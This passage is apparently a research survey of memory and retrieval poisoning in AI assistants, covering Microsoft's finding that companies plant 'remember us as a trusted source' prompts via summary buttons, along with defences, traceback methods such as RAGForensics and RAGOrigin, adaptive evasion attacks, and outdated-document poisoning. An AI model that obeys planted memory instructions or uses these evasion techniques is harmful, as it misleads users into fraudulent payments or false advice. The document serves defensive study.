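Microsoft (2026), in *Manipulating AI memory for profit: The rise of AI Recommendation Poisoning*, found businesses trying to plant promotional memories in the public's AI assistants. Its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Microsoft says that every case involved a real company, including one that sold security products, and that none involved hackers or scammers.

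The usual method is a button on a web page that offers an AI summary. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for adding these buttons is available, and its promoters market it as a way to get cited by AI.

Microsoft's count of links is evidence of attempts, since the company doesn't report how many people clicked them or how many assistants saved the memory. Microsoft demonstrates a successful memory write using an invented website, and says several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant. It documents no case of harm. The page's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on poisoned advice is hypothetical, as are its examples about investments and child safety.

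### Screening entries before saving them

One defence is to check each entry, or its source text, before storing it in memory. This works best when the checker is told what to look for. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of their attack on health records, and it flagged 261 of 270 attack requests to the health-records agent but none of the 225 aimed at the other two agents. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 82 of those 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests in one of the health-records tests.

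Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that used commands or repetition, and 43% of those that used false facts, invented successes or harmful skills. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. A false fact contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for instructions has little to detect.

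Warnings in the system prompt require fewer resources. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the warnings' wording, and the final version lowered the save rate for false memories to 6.2% or less on all six models. When the attacker's text was tuned against the warnings, the rate on Kimi K2.6 rose to 64.6%.

Gao and colleagues' results show how the three levels respond to different defences. The figures are the share of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

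| Defence | Openly harmful | Harmful together | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check for consistency before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| A model judges each entry before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

A check on single entries scores each entry m when it is written. At the second level, the harm comes from a set of entries, each of which may score well because it is plausible. At the third level, the harm also depends on a request that nobody has made yet. A stricter check isn't much of a solution, because it would reject ordinary facts about addresses, suppliers and reports, and the memory would no longer be useful.

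The table supports the claim that checks on single entries let through several times as many attacks at the second and third levels as the best check does at the first. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, which is too strong for their own examples. The dormant instruction names both the financial report and the outside address, so a careful reader could object to it on arrival, and the model acting as judge did bring the third level down from 77% to 19%. One of the three fragments also contains the attacker's address, which a list of approved addresses would catch.

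Strict screening can make a system less useful. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) warns that attack success rates measure neither excessive blocking nor how useful the system remains. A system that saves nothing would get a perfect score. In Gao and colleagues' tests, most defences left ordinary accuracy at about 93%, but a standard perplexity filter cut it from 94% to 61%.

### Signing entries

A signature shows who wrote an entry, whatever the entry contains. Srivastava and He had proposed signatures against their own attack, and Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, built and tested a version. Whenever the agent saves an entry, the server computes a short code from the text, the session number and the time, using a secret key:

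tag = HMAC(key, text ‖ session ‖ time)

HMAC is a standard function that uses a secret key to compute a tag for each entry, and nobody can forge the tag without the key. At retrieval, the system ignores any entry whose tag doesn't match. In 15 company scenarios, this cut the success rate of entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero.

The signature does nothing against an attacker who goes through the agent. A legitimate user's entries get valid tags, and so does a note that the agent writes after reading a poisoned page. Sharma therefore adds a second step. The system retrieves the m best matches, draws k of them at random, has the model answer, and repeats this n times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If t of the m matches are planted, the chance that a draw contains none of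 them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With m = 20, k = 5 and one planted entry, p is 0.75. Assume the worst, that every draw with a planted entry gives a malicious answer. The chance that at least three of five draws contain the entry is then 10.4%. Sharma measured 8.0%. In a separate test in which the agent itself wrote the false entry, the second step helped cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

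The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. The same formula gives 40% for two planted entries and 68% for three, and Dong and colleagues' attacker sent at least ten requests. The method also needs five answers for every question and a judge that can recognise a malicious answer. Recognising one is hard when the false entry concerns a company's own rules.

### Tying authority to origin

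Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, leaves false entries in the memory but limits what they can make the agent do. Defences that rely on an entry's content, or on its recorded ancestry, have a common weakness. An attacker can make untrusted text look trustworthy in three ways, which Louck calls laundering:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
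- A trusted tool repeats text that the attacker supplied.
- The attacker plants several entries that agree with one another.

Louck's scheme labels each entry on arrival by the channel it came through. The agent may act on entries from the user or a trusted tool, and it may use its own notes to inform an answer. It may not use outside text alone for either purpose, although it can still show the text to the user with its source. Anything made from several inputs takes the label of the least trusted one, so a summary of a web page stays as untrusted as the page.

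Before a consequential action such as a payment, the software checks whether an untrusted entry influenced the crucial detail, for example the payee. If so, the payment goes ahead only when two independent trusted sources confirm the payee or the user approves that exact payment. In Alice's case, the assistant could still suggest the agency from the hotel guide, but it couldn't pay the agency without that confirmation or approval.

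This approach also covers the second and third levels, because the label does not depend on content. Three harmless-looking fragments from a web page carry the same label as an openly harmful one, and so does a dormant instruction. In Louck's tests with eight models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one. Louck also used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three memory entries and two sessions, and gives a partly manual argument that the result holds for larger systems.

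All of this assumes the labels are right. The buttons that Microsoft found put a company's words into the user's prompt, so software that labels text by channel would record them as the user's unless it treats pre-filled prompts separately. Even with a correct label, a false entry from an authorised user, as in MINJA, would keep that user's authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that origin labels alone don't stop someone from repeating, reordering or leaving out user messages. If compaction drops Alice's message cancelling a booking, her earlier request for that booking still carries her label.

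Louck's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its answers, so a planted recommendation can still influence its advice. The false entry also stays in memory, and the agent can keep copying it into new entries until someone finds and removes it.

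## 2025: tracing a wrong answer to the documents behind it

In 2025, researchers began to automate the search for planted texts in document collections. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attackers will keep finding ways around answer-time filters, so operators should also trace planted texts after an attack and delete them. Operators can also use a traced text to find the website or upload route it came from, and fix or drop that source. Their method, RAGForensics, appeared in April 2025 and starts from a wrong answer that a user reported.

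A month later, a benchmark supported their view of filters. Five of the benchmark's researchers also worked on both RAGForensics and its successor, RAGOrigin, so they had an interest in filters doing badly.

### How well the filters worked

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks and seven defences on 15 collections: five standard ones and two enlarged versions of each. For each type of attack, they chose 100 questions per collection, leaving out any that already produced the attacker's answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered from the five closest texts, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. Seven attacks were designed to produce a false answer and six to produce a refusal, in which the planted text makes the system say it can't answer.

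The table gives the attack success rate on Natural Questions for three of the attacks:

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | Planted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 94% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 93% | 97% |
| Perplexity filter | Drops texts with improbable wording | 60% | 94% | 88% |
| Norm filter | Drops texts whose embeddings are unusually large | 61% | 94% | 87% |
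| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the texts support its answer | 57% | 41% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the texts with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines | 31% | 28% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | Drops suspicious clusters of texts, then adds the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The perplexity and norm filters did almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues explain that a large collection mixes so many kinds of writing that no threshold separates planted texts from genuine ones. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG fall back on what the model already knows, which worked well against refusals but much less against false answers. This approach would help even less with a company's hotel policy, which the model has never seen.

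TrustRAG kept the success rate of all 13 attacks at 6% or less on this collection, so the paper's verdict that such defences only partly reduce attacks is too harsh here. The bigger problem was accuracy. Under the false-answer attacks, TrustRAG answered 68% to 72% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for an ordinary system with no attack. The corresponding figures for the refusal attacks were 67% to 82% and 97% to 99%. According to its logs, TrustRAG often discarded all five retrieved texts when every one was genuine. A filter runs on every question, so its mistakes can affect any user, whereas tracing runs only after a report.

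### RAGForensics

RAGForensics needs full access to the collection, but can treat the search model and the language model as closed services. It works like this:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.
2. The system searches the collection with that question and takes the K closest texts, usually five.
3. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the text is true, and to explain its judgement before giving a yes or no.
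4. The system sets aside every text that got a yes and searches again, so lower-ranked texts move up.
5. It stops once the model has cleared K texts. If the operator deletes the flagged texts, the same question will then retrieve only texts that the model judged harmless.

The repeated search matters because an attacker may plant more texts than one search returns. On Natural Questions, RAGForensics worked about as well with 40 planted texts per question as with five.

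Formally, the aim is to choose a set P of texts to remove from the collection D so as to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(R(qᵢ, D ∖ P), qᵢ) matches tᵢ ]

qᵢ is a reported question, tᵢ is the wrong answer to it, and R is the search. The bracket is 1 if the system still gives the wrong answer after the removal and 0 otherwise. Deleting the entire collection would do very well on this formula, so a tracing method also has to keep its false alarms low.

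Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on the three collections from *PoisonedRAG*, using two versions of that attack and one attack that plants an instruction. For each combination, they gathered 50 wrong answers caused by the attack. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the genuine texts it examined. At the highest rate, about one genuine text would be lost for every seven reports, since RAGForensics examines at least five genuine texts per report. A simpler method, asking the answering model which texts it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

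After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks never succeeded on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, and succeeded 6% to 12% of the time on HotpotQA. But removing the texts often didn't lead the system to the right answer. It answered 52% to 56% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, 40% to 54% on HotpotQA and 80% to 84% on MS-MARCO.

They therefore suggest that the operator also add a short correct text for each reported question, with a tag that the system prompt tells the model to trust above everything else. Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%, unsurprisingly, since the operator had supplied the answers to those questions. The tag also creates a new risk, because an attacker who learned it could put it in a planted text.

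### RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, September 2025) reported that RAGForensics failed badly on refusal attacks. In one example, the planted text instructed the model to reply only that it could not provide false or misleading information. The judging model classified this as a standard disclaimer and did not flag the text. The paper's new method, RAGOrigin, replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a score.

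RAGOrigin first determines how many texts to examine. It ranks the collection by similarity to the reported question and splits the ranking into batches of K texts. It answers the question from each batch in turn, and another model checks whether the wrong answer recurs. Testing stops when exactly half of the batches tested have reproduced the wrong answer. If five planted texts fill the first batch and the second batch is clean, RAGOrigin examines ten texts. If planted texts produce the wrong answer in two batches, it continues until it has also found two clean ones.

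Each text u in those batches then gets three scores:

- **Embedding similarity, ES(u)**, is how close the text is to the question in the vector index.
- **Semantic correlation, SC(u)**, is the average log probability that a small language model gives to the words of the question after reading the text. It is high when the text makes the question easy to predict.
- **Generation influence, GC(u)**, is the average log probability that the same model gives to the words of the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

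The scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin subtracts the mean of each score over the examined texts and divides by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the three results:

RS(u) = (z_ES + z_SC + z_GC) / 3

Finally, RAGOrigin uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the texts into two groups by responsibility score, so nobody has to set a threshold. It flags the group with the higher average.

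### An example with five texts

Suppose an employee asks which agency to use for hotels, gets the name of a fraudulent one and reports it. The search had returned five texts, two of them planted. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Text | ES | SC | GC | z_ES | z_SC | z_GC | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted | 0.86 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| B: planted | 0.82 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
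| C: names the real agency | 0.74 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −0.29 | 0.17 | −0.64 | −0.25 |
| D: hotel price limits | 0.70 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.79 | −0.84 |
| E: flight bookings | 0.68 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −1.15 | −1.40 | −1.00 | −1.18 |

The largest gap is between B and C, and K-means puts A and B in the higher group. Text C is relevant to the question, so its SC is slightly above average, but it makes the fraudulent agency's name unlikely, so its GC lowers its overall score.

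RAGForensics would reach the same result by a different method. Its model would flag A and B and clear C, D and E. The second search would return C, D, E and two new texts, and if the model cleared the new ones too, the process would stop after checking seven texts.

The table leaves out the second batch of five texts, which RAGOrigin would also score. That batch is essential when all five retrieved texts are planted, because K-means always makes two groups and would label some of the planted texts as clean. When the researchers scored only the top five, the share of texts classified correctly fell as low as 20%, depending on the attack. When they used just one of the three signals, 89% to 100% were still classified correctly. The paper calls the single signals "poor and inconsistent", but its figures suggest that examining enough texts matters more than combining the signals.

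### RAGOrigin's results

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on five collections, with five false-answer attacks and four refusal attacks. They planted five texts per question and collected 100 wrong answers for each attack on each collection. The ranges cover all the collections:

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| False answers: planted texts missed | 0–7% | 0% |
| False answers: genuine texts flagged | 2–13% | 0–3% |
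| False answers: attack success after removal | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Refusals: planted texts missed | 36–88% | 0% |
| Refusals: genuine texts flagged | 0–5% | 0–3% |
| Refusals: attack success after removal | 55–97% | 0% |

RAGForensics also flagged more genuine texts here than in its own paper, although the two studies used different search models by default. RAGOrigin's accuracy stayed at 98% or higher when the researchers enlarged the Natural Questions collection to 16.7 million texts and when they reworded the users' questions. Tracing one report took at most about two seconds on eight high-end graphics processors, and the judging model cost no more than $0.0004.

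The results are very good for attacks that fit the method's assumption that a planted text ranks high for the reported question and makes the reported answer more likely. Neither method handles attacks meant to cause random wrong answers, and both deal with a single question and answer. Later methods such as MemAudit look for harmful entries in an agent's memory.

### Wrong answers that nobody reports

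If an attacker plants five texts for each of 100 questions and users report 20 of the wrong answers, perfect tracing would remove 100 planted texts and leave 400. The search is unlikely to find those 400 by accident, because PoisonedRAG texts rarely match any question but their own. Users are also least likely to report the most convincing false answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin with several attackers who had planted texts for different questions, where a user had reported a wrong answer to only one. RAGOrigin classified at least 99% of the texts correctly despite the other attacks, but tracing that one report does not alert the operator to them. Tracing can also miss texts planted for the reported question. RAGForensics checks only whether a text supports the reported answer, so it would miss one that supports a different false answer, and that text could cause the next error.

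One alternative is to check every question before the system answers it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called TRACE. It measures which words in the retrieved texts most influence the model to begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:", and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several texts. This requires access to the model's internals, which closed services don't provide.

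With three small models, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of the poisoned questions, and RAGForensics caught 85% to 99%. But TRACE was on its most sensitive setting, and on a more balanced one it caught 88% and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test of 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, because agreement among genuine passages can look like a coordinated attack. TRACE would also probably miss a single planted text, since even the sensitive setting looks for words that recur in three texts.

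### Honest mistakes and false reports

A wrong answer may come from the model's training, or from a genuine document that is mistaken or out of date. RAGForensics checks for the model's own errors by having the operator remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the wrong answer remains, RAGForensics attributes it to the model. The paper gives no error rate for this check, but in its HotpotQA tests, the false answer remained after removal in 6% to 12% of attacks. The check would have wrongly attributed these answers to the model.

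RAGOrigin asks the model the same question without any retrieved text. If the same wrong answer comes back, the model probably caused the error. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 errors per collection that had occurred without any attack, and the check recognised 97% of them.

That test used public questions, many of which a model could get wrong from its training alone. But a model could hardly produce a company's old 180-euro hotel limit on its own, so if the assistant quotes it, the check would trace the error to the collection. RAGOrigin would then probably flag the old policy, and so would RAGForensics, because its judge doesn't assess whether a text is true or who wrote it. Both would have found the cause, but an outdated policy needs a different repair from a planted one.

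Someone could also report a correct answer as wrong. If an attacker reports that "Sam Altman" is the wrong answer to who runs OpenAI, the judge in RAGForensics would probably flag every genuine page that names Altman. The search would then repeat until it found five texts that don't name him, so one false report could get many accurate pages flagged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is also vulnerable to false reports, and recommend that a person verify each report. They did not test either method against false reports.

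### Attackers who know the method

Both papers test their own method against attacks designed to evade it. In the attacks on RAGForensics, each planted text also contained either a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer or the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

RAGOrigin was tested against attacks that added a genuine passage, a planted text for another question, or a string optimised to lower the SC and GC scores. On Natural Questions, it missed none of the planted texts and flagged at most 4% of the genuine ones. Another test used pairs of texts that cause a false answer only when the model reads both, which are hard to detect with a method that scores texts one at a time. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of these. An attacker can't easily lower the similarity score, because a planted text that matches the question less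 closely may not reach the model.

Such tests offer limited reassurance because the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. RAGForensics passed its own tests in April 2025, but in September it failed against refusal attacks that other researchers had published in 2024 and had not designed to evade it.

### Deleting a chunk or a sentence

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole texts, which in a working system usually means chunks. If someone has slipped one false sentence into a long travel policy, deleting the chunk also removes the correct rules around it. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the sentence or phrase responsible. Their method, RAGCharacter, logs the exact passages in each prompt. After someone reports a wrong answer, it masks suspicious parts of those passages and reruns the question to see whether the error disappears.

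This would let an operator repair a passage and keep the rest, but the operator would also have to correct the original file. An overlapping chunk that the search did not return this time may contain the same sentence, and rebuilding the index will restore the sentence if it is still in the file.

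## October 2025 to September 2026: documents that were once correct

Suppose a shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60 and adds the new policy to its assistant's index without removing the old one. The old policy came from the shop's own staff, so a signature or an origin label would mark it as trustworthy. Xu (2026) notes in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that after a change from 30 to 60 days, both versions match a customer's question almost equally well.

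The date on a document usually records when someone wrote or uploaded it, so comparing dates doesn't reliably show which documents are outdated. A rule from 2009 may still be in force, while a notice from last month may have expired. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim et al., 2026) describes harder cases from laws, company policies and university regulations. For example, students who enrolled before 2021 may graduate under the old rules, so the old text is still correct, but only for them.

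Using the date of the question to choose a policy can also give the wrong answer. If the 60-day period applies only to purchases made from 1 July, a customer who bought a coat in June and asks about it in August still needs the old policy. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), which describes a working system, requires an answer to be based on the document in force and to fit the jurisdiction and the kind of person concerned.

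### Version graphs

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) deals with documents that have numbered versions, such as software manuals. In one example, a developer asks how stable a certain function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript. Ordinary RAG retrieves conflicting pages from versions 14, 15 and 16, and the model can't identify which one to use.

When it indexes documents, VersionRAG builds a graph with five levels: categories, documents, versions in order, the chunks of each version, and the changes between versions. A language model reads the title and version number from the first pages. A program then compares each version with the next, and the model describes the differences. For each question, a model identifies the relevant document and version, and the system searches only that version's chunks. If the question is about what changed,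 the system searches the change records instead.

On 100 questions about 34 documents, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly and ordinary RAG 58%. The 58% overstates how well ordinary RAG handles versions, because 40 of the questions did not depend on a version. On the other 60, VersionRAG scored 90% and ordinary RAG 38%, calculated from the published figures.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers used 869 software questions and four newer models. VersionRAG scored 84% to 94%, and ordinary RAG scored 34% to 58%. With one of the models, they also tested a simpler system that had no graph and only labelled each chunk with its document and version. It scored 85.5%, compared with 94.4% for the full system. Most of the benefit therefore came from labels that an operator could add to an ordinary vector index.

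The change records helped answer questions about changes that no document mentions. If an option appears in the manual for version 3.13 but not in the one for 3.12, neither manual states that 3.13 introduced it. Without the change records, accuracy on such questions fell by 28 points on average.

One reason not to delete old versions too eagerly is that they help the system identify when a change was made. With only 26% of the versions kept, the system named the exact version that introduced a change 20% of the time, down from 82%. It still placed the change between two surviving versions 85% of the time.

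VersionRAG would be less useful for the refund question, because customers don't name a policy version and the system can't convert a date into one. It also treats versions as a single sequence, but software makers often keep updating an older release after a newer one is out.

### Retiring one fact at a time

A new policy may change the refund period and leave every other rule in place. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NuggetIndex*, therefore store single facts, each with a validity interval [tₛ, tₑ). The interval covers the time when the fact is true, whatever the date of the document. For a question about time t, the system considers a fact only if

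tₛ ≤ t < tₑ

If the shop's change took effect on 1 July 2026, the interval for "30 days" ends on that date and the interval for "60 days" begins. A question about June then retrieves only "30 days", and a question about August retrieves only "60 days".

The difficult part is finding when an interval ends. NuggetIndex looks for an end date in the text, and for Wikipedia it also checks when a sentence disappeared from an article. A newer value can also end an older one's interval, but only if at least two independent sources support the newer value. Otherwise the system usually marks both values as contested and, depending on the setting, either presents them as disputed or leaves them out.

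The two-source rule stops a single false page from retiring a true fact. But a shop usually announces a new refund period in one official notice, which would not be enough to retire the old period. Someone who planted several false texts might satisfy the rule, and Zerhoudi and colleagues exclude coordinated misinformation from the system's scope.

The NuggetIndex paper tests its system on questions about Wikipedia facts that change over time. Of the relevant facts NuggetIndex returned, 93.1% were valid on the date in question, compared with 84.0% for ordinary passage search. The paper claims no loss of recall, but in its own results the share of needed facts found in the top 20 results fell from 49.7% to 34.3%.

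The system found only 66.7% of the end dates, so a third of the expired facts could still look current. The test also provides little evidence about the rule for retiring facts, because only 84 of 69,903 facts had been retired. Turning that part of the system off did not change the results.

Yadav's MemStrata has a simpler rule for when to withdraw a fact. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, for example (refund policy, period, 30 days), and retires the old value when it receives a new one for the same subject and relation. The decision doesn't use a similarity score or a language model.

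In four tests with renamed functions, changed settings, upgraded packages and restructured interfaces, MemStrata scored 0.95 to 1.00 and plain RAG scored 0.20 to 0.47. Yadav is affiliated with the company behind MemStrata and has a commercial interest in the result. The gap is also partly due to the model often declining to answer when it saw both the old and new values. When Yadav required an answer, plain RAG got 63% to 85% of the questions right and gave the old value for 15% to 40%. MemStrata gave the old value for at most 3%.

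Each test had only 20 or 30 cases, and the old and new sentences differed only in the value. MemStrata recognised about 97% of these changes, but only about 44% in a set of messier sentences, which Yadav set aside as flawed.

The rule also treats a fact that arrives later as newer. If someone uploads an archived copy of the 30-day policy next month, the copy could retire the 60-day policy. As Yadav describes it, the rule doesn't require a second source either, so a single planted fact could retire a true one.

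### When an old document overrules a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether models that can already give the current answer to a question still do so when given an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals (questions whose correct answer had changed), with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One concerns the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies.

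The researchers first asked each model every question without a document and kept only the set E of questions that it answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and asked again. The poisoning rate is the share of correct answers that the model lost:

P = (1/|E|) Σᵢ 1[answer to question i with the outdated document ≠ current answer]

The sum runs over the questions in E, so errors the model would have made anyway don't count. An unclear answer counts as lost.

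In the neutral condition, the prompt gave only the document's year and its recommendation. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures cover about 50 medical questions per model. In the other three fields, the document overturned 15% to 17% of Llama's correct answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen's under the neutral prompt.

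Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction to follow the document, the rates were:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

In every field, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It overturned far fewer in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), but these samples are small.

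The models followed good documents equally well. When six of the open models were given the current medical recommendation instead, none changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and they corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. RAG depends on models following documents that contradict their training, so making them less likely to do so in general would also make them harder to update.

The test is harsher than many real searches because the model was given only one short recommendation, with nothing to contradict it. A real index might also return the new version. But if the operator never added the new version, or the search ranks it too low, the model's situation is much the same as in the test.

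### The same text on two dates

Ahmed and colleagues then chose 50 reversals with a clear date on which the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave a model the same old evidence, question and two possible answers twice, changing only the date on which it had to imagine answering. One date fell before the recommendation ended and the other fell after. A model that uses the dates well should give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

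The score is

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also gave the date on which the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
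| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched answers correctly in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases with dates alone, and in all 50 with the end date in a table.

Ahmed and colleagues see the first column as a failure to judge whether evidence still applies. This is somewhat unfair, because even a careful person with a guideline from 2019 and a question from 2025 couldn't tell from those two dates that the guideline had been withdrawn in 2023. Either way, the index should supply an end date, because large models can use one.

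Asking the model whether a document is out of date is unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When researchers separately told it to follow outdated recommendations, it lost 35 of 53 correct answers, even though it could recognise such recommendations as outdated.

### Favouring recent text

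If an index has no end dates, an operator can still rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their program took the four documents most similar to the question and gave each one a new score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 0.1 if the text contains wording about replacing an earlier rule, and 0 otherwise.

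With correct dates, this lowered the poisoning rate in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but the rate was still 53% to 61%. Without dates, the effect was close to zero, and with wrong dates, the program never put the current document first.

The formula can also rank a barely relevant new document above a relevant old one that is still in force. This test could not reveal that serious problem because the newest document was always the right one. Suppose the oldest document in the index is a fire-safety rule that is still in force. With a similarity of 0.85, it scores 0.425, while a brand-new notice that barely relates to the question, with a similarity of 0.40, scores 0.70. Apart from the small bonus for replacement wording, the oldest document can beat the newest only if its similarity is more than 1 higher, which almost never happens with real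 text.

Xu's scoring method has the same weakness. In a small synthetic test of changing policies, it raised the share of questions with the right document in first place from 31% to 62%. But by default it halves a text's freshness score every 30 days, while an expired text gets a fixed 0.05. After about 130 days, a rule still in force therefore has a lower freshness score than an expired one.

A language model that ranks search results may add its own bias toward passages that look newer. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers attached invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up. The average date in the upper half of the results moved forward by four to 15 months, depending on the model and the test collection.

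Strict date filters can be worse than no filter. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' test, the share of needed facts found fell from 49.7% to 0.2% when a filter kept only documents dated within 180 days of the time in question. A page written in 2023 may be the best source on 2020, and this filter would discard it.

Nam and colleagues got a similar result when they filtered documents by the dates when rules took effect. On their 12,000 synthetic questions, the filter lowered the ranking score of keyword search from 0.209 to 0.168, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their own method raised the score to 0.282 by gradually lowering a document's rank as the question's date moved further from the period when its rule applied. Even a filter with the correct dates reached only 0.332, so dates were not the only difficulty.

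### End dates and links between versions

An index that can handle the refund question needs more than an upload date. With invented dates, the entries might look like this:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refund period | 30 days | 60 days |
| Uploaded | 5 March 2023 | 20 June 2026 |
| Valid from | 1 March 2023 | 1 July 2026 |
| Valid until | 30 June 2026 | No end date yet |
| Applies to | Purchases in that period | Purchases in that period |
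| Link | Replaced by the new policy | Replaces the old policy |

The operator can then keep the old policy for June purchases without offering it to someone who bought a coat in August. This works only if the search software checks these fields. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests for this check in five memory systems that mark facts as invalid.

Links also have to show whether a document replaces another or changes only part of it and leaves the rest in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, whose publisher records both kinds of change. Four models judged whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. Given only titles, dates and summaries, the judges wrongly treated 6 to 9 of 48 partly updated standards as replaced. With a correct record, three of the judges made no such mistakes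 and the fourth made four. The judges also caught at least 47 of 48 citations of standards that had been replaced.

The researchers then removed half of the 48 replacement links, so the record wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The judges caught this many of the 24:

| Judge | No record | Record with missing links | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
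| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

For these 24 standards, an incomplete record was worse than none, because the judges trusted it over evidence they could otherwise read correctly. Changing "in force" to the more accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little, and the judges caught between 0 and 11 of the 24. The warning worked much better for three of the judges, but those three also went back to treating more of the partly updated standards as replaced. Someone still has to find and add the missing links.

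## Spring to autumn 2026: finding harmful entries in an agent's memory

Suppose an agent has booked hotels through a fraudulent agency for a month before anyone notices. Its memory holds several thousand entries, nearly all written by the agent itself, and the operator has to find the one or more that led it to use that agency.

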